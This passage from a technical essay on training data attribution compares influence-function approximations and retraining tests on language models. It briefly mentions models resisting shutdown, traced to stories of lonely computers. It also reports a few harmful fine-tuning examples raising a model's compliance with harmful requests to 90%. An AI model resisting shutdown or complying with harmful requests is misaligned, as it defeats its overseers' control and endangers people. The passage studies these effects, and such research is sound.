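Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's predictions by removing a random 1% of the training data and retraining with the same initial parameters and data order. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier method. They also tested Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions by training small added matrices. There the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier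 methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude.

This is strong evidence that a tangent line can predict the effect of a real change in training data, as long as the line is computed for the same run. It is less clear evidence that the other methods are bad at their own tasks. TRAK, for example, estimates an average over runs, so a test on one fixed run penalises it for missing effects specific to that run. MAGIC's accuracy also declined as the share of removed data rose to 20%, where the response curve can depart further from its tangent line.

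The method requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in a document's weight changes the slope only slightly. Many standard training setups aren't smooth in this sense. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest modifying the setup, or training for a few hundred updates first and treating the result as the initial parameters. The second option leaves out the earliest documents, whose effects may be among the most interesting.

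The main obstacle for large models is computation, because each query takes three to five times as much as training the model. That was only about 15 minutes for the CIFAR-10 classifier, but explaining a single reply from a frontier model would take as much computation as several pretraining runs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation when there are many queries. One backward pass can handle any weighted sum of the queries' gradients, so they choose a few informative sums and estimate the individual scores from those. The largest model they tested was a 92-million-parameter language model trained on short children's stories. Even a single query still requires going back through the whole training run.

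### Errors in following a run

The formulas above use plain gradient descent, but developers train most language models with AdamW. This optimiser keeps a running average of past gradients and divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients are. Removing a document changes both, which affects later updates in ways those formulas leave out.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They removed one document from one update, left everything else in the run unchanged, and compared the resulting change in a validation example's loss with predictions from two formulas. The table shows the Spearman correlations. All the models were trained with AdamW.

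| Model | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for plain gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

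Using the formula for the right optimiser helped every time, and it raised the correlation by at least 74% for both language models. But even the AdamW formula did poorly at the highest learning rates. In the smaller networks, Deng and colleagues traced most of the remaining error to the tangent-line approximation. Each update adds a little error, larger steps add more, and the errors build up over the rest of the run. For documents seen near the end of training, the ranking within a batch was almost perfect at every learning rate.

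A tangent line fails for a single document in Deng and colleagues' work, while MAGIC's works for 1% of a dataset. The training setups are probably part of the reason, since MAGIC needs smooth ones and Deng and colleagues used ordinary ones. In a setup that isn't smooth, a tiny change can grow until the changed run follows a different path from the original, and then the slope at zero is accurate only for changes much smaller than one document. MAGIC's test also adds up the effects of many documents, so individual errors can cancel.

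The same trade-off appears when developers use these scores to select data during training. Deng and colleagues chose training examples by their predicted effect some number of updates later. Predicting further ahead captured more of an example's later effect, but the prediction became less accurate. For a small network on MNIST, the best number of updates was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

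### When the seed matters more than the document

So far the seed has stayed fixed. When it varies, detecting the effect of a single document can take a very large number of runs. Suppose a query's log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats across seeds, and adding a document raises it by 0.001 nats on average. Making the effect twice as large as its standard error would take about 80,000 runs with the added document and 80,000 without it. Using the same seeds in both groups helps only while the paired runs stay close together.

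In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) looked for this problem in image classifiers small enough to retrain without each training image in turn. They used 150 images of three handwritten digits and, separately, 500 images from CIFAR-10. They trained ten networks both with and without each image and kept the last five checkpoints of each network. They then tested whether each training image's effect on the loss for each test image differed significantly from zero.

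With different initial parameters, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10. When only the order of the images varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so the initial parameters were the larger source of noise. Few pairs of training and test images had clear effects in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for those that did.

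The exact p-values are somewhat suspect. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so an average of 0.692 suggests a problem with the test. One possible cause is that the variance calculation compares every run with the image to every run without it, including runs that started from different parameters. This counts seed differences that would partly cancel if only matched runs were compared.

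The SOURCE experiments support the same conclusion without using p-values. Every method's linear datamodeling score dropped sharply when each retraining run left out only one example. Influence functions predicted the effect of single removals well in linear models that Bae and colleagues solved exactly, where retraining had no noise. Much of the poor agreement in neural networks could therefore come from noise in the retraining results rather than errors in the influence estimates.

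### A distribution of models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) includes the randomness of training in its definition of influence. A corpus and a training procedure define a probability distribution over final models, and each run draws one model from it. A document's influence is the difference between the distributions with and without that document in the corpus.

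That difference can be in how much predictions vary between runs rather than in their average. In a small regression problem, removing one training point changed the average prediction most, while removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A ranking by average effect would miss the second point's effect on variability. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also used influence functions to choose handwritten digits whose removal would make a network's output vary less between runs, and retraining without those digits confirmed that it did.

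To estimate the distribution without a document, they train several models on the full corpus and shift each one by its own slope divided by $N$. Unrolled differentiation can supply the slopes. They prove that ordinary influence functions can too, in the limit of long training, under conditions that don't include convexity or a unique minimum:

- The Hessian of the training loss and the gradient of the document's loss are bounded and don't change too abruptly.
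- The learning rate shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the steps could still cover any distance, and the parameters and their slopes stay bounded.
- The run settles at a local minimum and not at a saddle point, where the loss still curves downwards in some direction.
- The document doesn't push along the flat directions at that minimum.
- The other curvatures there stay above some positive number.
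- From any nearby point, following the gradient leads to a minimum quickly enough.

The slope from unrolled differentiation then approaches $-H^{+}\nabla L(z_m)$, where $H^{+}$ inverts the Hessian in the curved directions and ignores the flat ones. Any remaining part of the slope lies in the flat directions and depends on the history of the run. Runs can end at different minima, so each has its own influence function.

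In the one-parameter example, order stops mattering because the response factor of a document that keeps recurring until training ends approaches 11.1 no matter when it first appeared. The condition on flat directions is necessary because nothing in those directions reverses the effect of earlier updates. At a learning rate of 1, a document with a gradient of 0.1 in a flat direction would have a slope of size 1 after 10 updates and 100 after 1,000.

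On a regression task predicting concrete strength, the changes predicted by influence functions and by unrolled differentiation reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The agreement was better at smaller learning rates, and the measured output hardly depended on the flat directions. These results support the theorem for a small network trained for a long time. A language model that reads most documents once and stops before its parameters settle is far from the theorem's limit.

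Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", and that influence functions should match the distribution of retrained models instead of any single one. That standard is reasonable, but shifting each model by its slope misses changes in the share of runs that reach each outcome. Suppose half of all runs end with a probability of 0.9 for some answer and half with 0.1, and extra weight on a document barely changes either value. If one more copy of the document raises the share of runs ending at 0.9 to 51%, the average log-probability rises by 0.022 nats. The slope within almost every run is zero, so averaging the slopes over any number of seeds would predict no change.

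### One run or many

Whether to study one training run or the distribution of runs depends on the question. An auditor asking why a released model gives a particular reply needs to study one run, since other seeds would have produced models that nobody released. The relevant counterfactual keeps the original seed and document order, and MAGIC comes closest to computing it. The computation requires a full record of the training run, which people outside the company that trained the model rarely have.

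The answer may still depend partly on chance. If the Hal scene had a large effect because it appeared in one of the last batches, that would be true of this model but would be weak evidence about stories of lonely computers in general. The claim that such stories make models more likely to resist shutdown is about many possible runs, with the stories in many positions. Testing it requires averaging over seeds and orders, or training several models on different corpora.

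A developer choosing data for the next model also needs the distribution over runs, because the next run will have a new seed and order. Even accurate knowledge of the last run may not be enough. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to show it next. If the developer is worried about a rare but dangerous behaviour, the share of runs in which it appears may matter more than the average.

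An ordinary influence score uses the final parameters of one run and does not account for where a document appeared during training. In the single pass with 50 batches, the score matched the average effect over positions almost exactly but was wrong for nearly every individual position. Even where the approximations hold, it is therefore better interpreted as the expected effect of a copy placed at random than as the effect of the copy actually used in training.

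## Errors from approximating the curvature

Nobody can evaluate the formula $-\nabla f^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m)$ exactly for a large language model, because the matrix $G$ is too big. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) notes that inverting $G$ takes memory proportional to the square of the number of parameters and operations proportional to the cube. With 52 billion parameters and two bytes per entry, $G$ would fill more than five billion terabytes. A computer doing $10^{18}$ operations per second would need over four million years to invert it.

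Published scores therefore rely on approximations. Some add numerical error, while others change the counterfactual, so even an exact calculation would give a different number.

### Leaving the curvature out

The approximation that needs the least computation replaces $G+\lambda I$ with the identity matrix, leaving the dot product of the two gradients. This score corresponds to the counterfactual of taking a single training step on the document. In the two-token model, an A document scores 0.81 instead of 9 for the query A, and a B document scores −0.09 instead of −1. The approximation preserves the order of the documents here only because the model has one parameter.

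Researchers still use this shortcut. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which traces misaligned behaviour to training examples, uses the cosine similarity between gradients at the last checkpoint, on the grounds that estimating the Hessian takes too much computation. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses the same measure because it retrieved training images that looked like the test image, while influence functions often retrieved outliers. But outliers can have a lot of influence on a model, so retrieving similar-looking images isn't evidence that the scores are accurate.

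### LiSSA

Koh and Liang used LiSSA, which never builds the matrix. It only needs products of $G$ with a vector, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Starting from the query's gradient, $r_0 = v$, it repeats

$$r_j = v + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde G+\lambda I)\big)\,r_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde G$ is an estimate of $G$ from a small batch and $\alpha$ is a step size. If $\alpha$ is small enough, $\alpha r_j$ approaches $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$.

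With a curvature of 0.09, $\alpha = 1$, $v = 1$ and no damping, the partial sums are 1, 1.91, 2.74, approaching $1/0.09 \approx 11.1$. After 100 terms the result is almost exact. With a curvature of 0.001 the answer should be 1,000, but 100 terms give only 95. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* shows that stopping after $J$ terms is roughly equivalent to adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. In this example the added damping is 0.01, which would give $1/(0.001 + 0.01) \approx 91$.

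LiSSA adds only numerical error, which more iterations reduce. The steepest direction limits the step size $\alpha$, which slows progress in all the flat directions. An accurate answer can therefore take thousands of iterations, and the whole calculation must be repeated for each query.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) instead builds an approximation to $G$ that is small enough to invert. It first treats the layers separately, by setting all the curvature between them to zero. It then simplifies each layer's block. For one token, the gradient of a layer's weights contains every product of an entry of the layer's input $a$ with an entry of $s$, the gradient with respect to the layer's output. This is the Kronecker product $a \otimes s$. K-FAC replaces an average of products with a product of averages:

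$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes ss^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[ss^\top\big].$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, and its block of $G$ has 16 trillion entries. The two averages together have 17 million entries, and inverting each one gives the inverse of their Kronecker product.

The gradients $s$ have to come from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, not from the tokens in the corpus. In the two-token model that stopped training at $p(A) = 0.2$, the average squared gradient over sampled tokens is $0.2\times0.8^2+0.8\times0.2^2 = 0.16$, which is the Gauss-Newton curvature. The average over the corpus is 0.10, and using it instead would make every score 1.6 times too large. The two averages agree only if training has converged.

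A product of averages is accurate when the size of a layer's inputs is unrelated to the size of its output gradients. Suppose an input equals 1 for 1% of tokens and 0 for the rest, and the squared output gradient is 1 for those tokens and 0.01 elsewhere. The true curvature of the weight is 0.01. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input by the average squared gradient, giving $0.01 \times 0.0199 \approx 0.0002$, so without damping this weight's contribution to a score is about 50 times too large.

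EK-FAC corrects this error. It keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the average squared gradient along each one, which gives 0.01 in the example. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* notes that the corrected matrix is provably at least as close to the layer's true block as K-FAC's matrix is, in total squared error. But any error in the eigenvectors' directions remains.

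The correction also helps with text, where a passage's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. For a passage of 512 tokens, the average squared gradient would be 512 times that of one token if the tokens' gradients were independent, and $512^2$ times if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues estimated the eigenvectors as if tokens were independent, then measured the curvature along each eigenvector with gradients from whole passages. For their largest models, they also split each layer into smaller blocks to save memory.

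EK-FAC still treats layers separately, so a score is a sum of one term per layer. Each term is the score the document would have if all the other layers stayed frozen. Suppose the logit in the two-token model is the sum of two parameters in different layers. The exact score is still 9, but adjusting either parameter alone could produce the whole change in the logit, so each layer scores 9 and the total is 18. Layers can also interact in the opposite way, which makes the total too small.

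K-FAC and EK-FAC therefore estimate the same counterfactual with added numerical error, and unlike with LiSSA, more computation doesn't remove it. But they are fast. Grosse and colleagues timed LiSSA and EK-FAC on 10 queries and found EK-FAC orders of magnitude faster, even including the time to fit it, with a similar correlation with the PBRF. Most of the time saved comes from fitting EK-FAC only once per model, so the saving would be smaller for a single query.

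*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) compared EK-FAC with the explicit curvature matrix in models small enough for that matrix to be built, and found cosine similarities between 0.997 and 0.9996. This is excellent agreement in direction, but cosine similarity doesn't measure differences in size, and small models may be easier to approximate.

### Freezing part of the model

Grosse and colleagues computed scores only for the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. They held the other parameters fixed, including the embeddings and the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Recent work such as *From Reweighting to Rewriting* also fits EK-FAC only to MLP layers.

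This restriction changes the counterfactual, so the score now estimates how the reply's log-probability would respond if extra weight on the document could alter only the MLP layers. In the two-parameter version of the token model, freezing one parameter leaves the exact score at 9, because the other can make up for it. With a damping of 0.09, freezing lowers the score from 6 to 4.5. If the change could be made only through the frozen parameter, the score would be zero, no matter how much the model learned from the document.

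Grosse and colleagues compute influence only through the MLP parameters because MLP layers hold most of a transformer's parameters and earlier research located factual knowledge there. The second reason is more convincing for "George Washington" than for the shutdown reply, where the model also has to keep track of who is speaking. They acknowledge that they probably miss some influence through the other parameters.

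Some researchers compute influence scores from only the last layer. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread roughly evenly across the layers they studied, with the more abstract patterns concentrated in the middle, so the last layer alone would miss much of that influence.

### Compressing the gradients

Even with a fast inverse, computing a gradient for every training passage in a full corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues shared this work among many queries. To fit the queries' gradients in memory, they approximated each gradient matrix with a rank-32 matrix, which changed the scores very little on the 52-billion-parameter model.

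Another option is to compress the training gradients and keep them for later queries. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, did this with a method called TrackStar. They used random projection to reduce each gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model to 65,536 numbers. The stored gradients for 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) keeps only one bit per number, which would need less than 3 terabytes for the same number of passages and values per gradient.

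A randomly projected score is the exact score for a model whose parameters can move only along a few random directions. Nobody wants to know about that model, so projection is useful only as an approximation to the original score. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, worked out when it is a good one. Without damping, the projection needs at least as many dimensions as there are directions with non-zero curvature, which in a large network can be close to the number of training examples. With damping, the requirement grows with the effective dimension

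$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda},$$

where $\mu_j$ are the curvatures. Suppose 1,000 directions have a curvature of 1 and a million have a curvature of 0.001. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the effective dimension is about 10,800, compared with about a million directions in total.

The guarantee limits the error only relative to the scores that the document and the query each have with themselves, so a small score between the two could consist mostly of projection error. Another error, which Hu and colleagues call leakage, occurs when part of the query's gradient lies in directions where the corpus has no curvature. This is more likely when the query is unlike anything in the training data.

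Sindlinger and colleagues found that the type of compression can matter more than the choice between K-FAC and EK-FAC. With the same compression, the two methods ranked training sentences almost identically, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.97. Rankings from rank-32 compression of the queries and from random projection had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75. The experiment had no exact scores to show which compression method was more accurate. It also used only 16 pairs of queries per grammatical pattern and ranked sentences by the difference between two similar scores, which magnifies small errors.

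### Dividing by the gradient's length

TrackStar also divides each gradient by its length, so its scores are cosines between −1 and 1. Chang and colleagues found that without this step the top results often included long, irrelevant passages, because such passages tend to have large gradients.

The scores then cannot be interpreted in nats. In the two-token model, every A document scores 1 and every B document scores −1, although adding a copy of an A document changes $\log p(A)$ by 0.085 and adding a copy of a B document changes it by −0.010.

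Normalising can also favour very short texts. Suppose one sentence has a gradient in the query's direction. A longer passage contains that sentence and 24 others, whose gradients have the same length but are orthogonal to the query's gradient and to each other. Adding either text would raise the query's log-probability by the same amount, to first order. But the sentence alone scores 1, while the passage scores 0.2 because the passage's gradient is five times as long.

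The normalised score has its own counterfactual meaning. Chang and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to relative influence, which identifies the document that changes the query's loss most for a limited change in overall loss. Normalising gives documents with small gradients more weight relative to others. This could help find the source of a memorised fact, because it removes much of the factor $1-p$ that shrinks the source's ordinary score.

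TrackStar's curvature matrix mixes gradients from the training data with gradients from the queries, and the queries get a weight of 0.90 or 0.99. This suppresses features that all the queries share, such as the template of the question. It also makes a document's score for one query depend on which other queries the researcher included, so the score is harder to interpret.

These changes still improved the ranking in one direct test. Chang and colleagues took a single training step on each of the ten highest-ranked Wikipedia sentences and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The average rise was 0.35% when they ranked by plain dot product, 0.65% when they also normalised, and 0.85% when they added a curvature correction as well. This is surprising, since the dot product is the right first-order prediction for one step of plain gradient descent. Chang and colleagues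 think the corrections reduce noise. The optimiser may be another reason, because they trained with Adafactor, which usually limits unusually large updates.

### Does better curvature improve agreement with retraining?

A more accurate inverse of the curvature matrix doesn't necessarily make influence scores better at predicting the effects of retraining. It gives a better estimate of the PBRF's slope, but the PBRF can differ a lot from retraining. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter*, using MLPs small enough to compute the exact Hessian and trained to classify 8-by-8-pixel images of digits. They retrained on 100 random halves of the data with 50 seeds each, and used the linear datamodeling score to measure how well the influence scores agreed with the retraining results.

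Agreement generally fell with each approximation, from the exact Hessian down to K-FAC. The table shows how much each of the four steps contributed to the total curvature error and the total loss of agreement in an eight-layer network.

| Step | Error, 10 epochs | Error, 100 | Error, 1,000 | Lost agreement, 10 epochs | Lost agreement, 100 | Lost agreement, 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
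| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 3% | 0% | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Separating the layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| EK-FAC within each layer | 30% | 27% | 51% | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 58% | 41% | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The paper's abstract attributes most of the curvature error and most of the lost agreement to K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues. The results support this for the curvature error in most settings, but not for the lost agreement, of which the eigenvalues account for at most 46% in any network tested. Separating the layers, which EK-FAC also does, causes little of the curvature error but almost half of the lost agreement after 1,000 epochs.

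Sindlinger and colleagues saw hardly any difference between K-FAC and EK-FAC, perhaps because they used damping, which Hong and colleagues did not. In the earlier example, K-FAC's curvature of 0.0002 instead of 0.01 made a contribution 50 times as large as it should have been. With a damping of 0.01, it would be only about twice as large.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* isolates numerical error more cleanly because it keeps the damping and the counterfactual fixed. Its method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC's answer, then repeatedly measures its error using products with the actual $G$ and applies EK-FAC to correct it. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations.

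ASTRA's scores matched retraining better than EK-FAC's did in almost all settings, which were two regression tasks, three MLP image classifiers, a ResNet-9 and a fine-tuned GPT-2. The largest gain was for the ResNet-9, where the linear datamodeling score rose from 0.25 to 0.6 with influence scores averaged over several models. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional networks like this one, so the gain may be smaller for a transformer.

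The paper also shows that the improvement comes from the low-curvature directions, which LiSSA reaches last. On two of the image datasets, these directions contained much of the useful information, and keeping only the high-curvature directions made the scores agree less well with retraining.

But in many settings ASTRA's score for a single model was only around 0.5, so most of the remaining disagreement must come from something other than the inverse. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, TrackStar scored 0.18 against 400 retrained models, EK-FAC 0.26, SOURCE 0.39 and MAGIC 0.98. They followed MAGIC's original test, which favours MAGIC, but a better inverse would still have to raise EK-FAC's score nearly fourfold to match MAGIC's.

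## Retraining tests on language models

Researchers test influence scores on language models in three main ways. In a relevance test, they check whether the highest-scoring documents share content with the query, such as a fact. In a ranking test, they change the training data and check whether high-scoring documents have a larger effect than others. In an effect-size test, they check whether the measured quantity changes by the predicted amount.

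A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, keyword search found almost all the documents that stated Yu and colleagues' invented facts, but it can't predict the effect of training on one more copy.

### Finding documents with the right content

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a relevance test on GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. They chose four grammatical patterns:

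- existential "there", which allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars";
- reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself" and not "herself";
- wh-islands, which they test with questions such as "which girls ran?" and the incorrect "which ran girls?";
- negative polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation.

In one retraining test, automatic filters removed the sentences that showed a pattern, and a second model was trained on the rest. For the largest model, removing sentences with negative polarity items lowered accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, where chance is 50%. The relevance test used only the queries that the model trained on the full data got right and the model trained on the filtered data got wrong.

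The best method's ten highest-ranked sentences showed the pattern 86% of the time for existential "there", up to 51% for wh-islands and negative polarity items, and 30% for reflexives, where keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the figure was at most 35% in the openly licensed text and 26% in a separate model trained on Wikipedia.

In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. An overlapping 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to their use of cosine scores. Taking a cosine divides by the gradient's length, which favours very short texts, as with TrackStar.

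The other misses may not be errors. The retraining removed every sentence with a pattern at once, not one sentence at a time as in leave-one-out retraining. Each sentence with "himself" could have a tiny but accurate score, like each of the 200 copies of the Hal scene, and a higher score for "the boy hurt his knee" could also be accurate. Testing this would require retraining without the top-ranked sentences, which this design does not include.

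Existential "there" had the best relevance result, and it was also the pattern that the larger models could most easily learn without direct examples. Removing the sentences that contain it lowered accuracy by 23 points in the model trained on 68 million tokens, but the larger models stayed well above chance. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some sentences, and the pattern also seems easy to learn.

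Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, which makes the results for facts hard to interpret. The full Wikipedia model knew 261 facts that the filtered model did not. But accuracy on the 3,221 facts tested fell by only 3.2 percentage points, a net loss of about 100 facts. The filtered model must therefore have known roughly 160 facts that the full model did not. They explain such gains by the loss of competing answers. With Warsaw gone from the corpus, for example, the model can correctly answer Prague when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance probably accounts for some of the changes too, since the two models started from the same parameters but read their text in different orders. The full model's knowledge of some of the 261 facts may therefore not have depended on the removed sentences.

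Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reported much worse results. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, by training small added matrices. In one experiment, the data contained 20 harmful examples and 230 benign ones. Fine-tuning on this mixture raised the rate at which Llama 2 complied with harmful requests from 0.24% to 90%. Fine-tuning on only benign examples raised it only to 0.48%, so the harmful examples as a group clearly caused the change.

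For harmful queries to this Llama 2 model, three influence methods ranked a harmful example first 0.1%, 0.3% and 7.3% of the time, compared with 8% for a random choice. RepSim, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts, did so 97.7% of the time. The influence methods did slightly better on Mistral, at 10% to 21%.

Random errors in the scores would give about 8%, so a result of 0.1% means something systematically favoured benign examples. The factor $1-p$ may have caused this, if the model had fitted the formulaic harmful answers more closely than the varied benign ones.

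The results also depended heavily on the task. On arithmetic problems of ten types, the example ranked highest by the influence methods was of the right type at least 94% of the time. On sentences that each expressed one of five emotions, the top-ranked example had the right emotion 27% to 44% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and about 90% for RepSim.

RepSim's success shows that it finds similar examples, but these may not be the ones with the largest effect on training. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared the rankings of 12 attribution methods. Gradient-based methods agreed only weakly with methods based on internal representations or shared words, and the agreement varied with the task. Without retraining, such a comparison can't show which ranking is better, but it suggests that the methods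 measure different things.

Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the methods can still perform similarly in applications because they agree on which of two documents matters more, even if their full rankings differ. Their evidence doesn't support this distinction very well. They use a logistic regression with one weight and no constant to predict one method's choice within each pair from the difference between the other method's two scores. This model can do little except keep or reverse the other method's order, so its accuracy is close to $(1+|\tau|)/2$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation between the full rankings. The accuracy therefore measures the same agreement as $\tau$, on a different scale.

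### Removing high-scoring documents

Dai and colleagues retrained 67-million-parameter language models without sentences that a relevance test would count as misses. The full corpus had 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that did not show the pattern directly, about 2.5% of the corpus. As a control, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Each retrained model started from the same initial parameters as the original and was trained on the remaining sentences in the same order. The researchers repeated the experiment with five sets of initial parameters.

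Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than the random control did for every pattern and every set of initial parameters. Averaged over the five runs, the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across patterns, with a median of about 12. The effect was specific to the pattern, since removing sentences chosen for a different pattern typically lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

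For five patterns, the corpus contained enough direct examples to remove 60,000 of those instead. The table shows accuracy after each removal, in percent.

| Pattern | Nothing removed | Random | Keyword search | Direct examples | High-scoring indirect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and verb agree in number | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| The same, across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 64.2 |
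| The same, across a phrase such as "of lights" | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Passive verbs | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Phrases such as "more than 5" and "at least 5" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 40.1 |

Sentences without the pattern therefore mattered more than sentences with it. The comparison slightly favors the indirect examples, because Dai and colleagues chose them by score and the direct ones at random. It still shows that a sentence can be influential without containing what the query is about, so low precision in a relevance test is weak evidence against an influence score.

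There is also some evidence that the order within the top 60,000 sentences is informative. For agreement between words such as "this" and the noun that follows, removing all 60,000 lowered accuracy by 8.6 points more than the control did, and removing only the top 20,000 produced almost two thirds of that effect (5.4 points).

Some of the largest drops are strange. Accuracy fell from 55% to 6% on the pattern that includes sentences such as "It's herself who Karen criticized". Guessing at random would get about half the pairs right, but the retrained models scored the ungrammatical sentence higher almost every time.

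The selection method could explain this. The ranking selects sentences that favour the correct answer, so removing them leaves those that favour the wrong one. Dai and colleagues point out that their test sentences come from templates with a limited vocabulary, and that removal may shift the model's preferences about those templates when it has not learned the pattern well. The high-scoring text clearly affects results on the test sentences, but this doesn't mean that the model had learned a general rule from it.

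The experiment tests retraining from scratch without a large group of sentences, which is still very different from leaving out one. Dai and colleagues also divided each score by a measure of the sentence's gradient size. They say their retraining results don't show that scores predict the magnitude of an effect.

Quirke and colleagues ran a similar test on individual tokens. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology that could be misused, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062 nats, which lowers the probability of an answer by about 6%. Removing a random 10% raised the loss by 0.003 nats. The ratio of 21 is large partly because random removal had so little effect.

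Li and colleagues changed the training data most drastically, fine-tuning new models on only the examples that each method ranked highest. The examples chosen by RepSim gave better accuracy on the emotion and grammar tasks, while all methods did about equally well on arithmetic. This test is useful for somebody choosing a small training set. But because it removes all the other examples, a method can fail it by choosing many examples that teach the same thing, even if each individual score is right.

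### Deleting, up-weighting and rewriting the same examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* tests the inference from scores to training effects more directly, because it gives high-scoring examples more weight as well as removing them. The experiments used 64,000 instruction-response examples and four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviour studied was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. It was measured as the average log-probability of suitable refusals to 300 such questions.

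For each model, the paper selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and the 1,600 lowest-scoring examples, each group making up 2.5% of the data. It then compared retraining runs in which a group was deleted, its weight was doubled, or its responses were rewritten while the instructions were kept. Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order. The control runs applied the same changes to random examples.

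If the scores were right, doubling the weight of the highest-scoring examples should increase abstention and deleting them should reduce it. The lowest-scoring examples should have the opposite effects. Retraining did not reliably produce these results. The effects were small and sometimes went in the wrong direction, and they did not grow steadily with larger weights or when the number of examples increased from 800 to 3,200.

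Rewriting the responses had much stronger effects. Replacing responses with refusals in the highest-scoring group of training examples raised the share of unanswerable questions that the 7-billion-parameter model declined from 47% to 60%. Doing the same in the lowest-scoring group raised it to 63%, while rewriting random examples raised it to only 50%.

The paper repeated the comparison for refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's results on HarmBench, a set of such requests; higher scores are safer. Without intervention, the model scored 0.841.

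| Change to 1,600 examples | Highest-scoring | Lowest-scoring | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

All of these numbers are rounded multiples of 1/320, which suggests that the test had 320 requests. The standard error of a score near 0.84 would then be about 0.02, so the effects of deleting and doubling could all be noise. Only rewriting the responses to comply had a clear effect.

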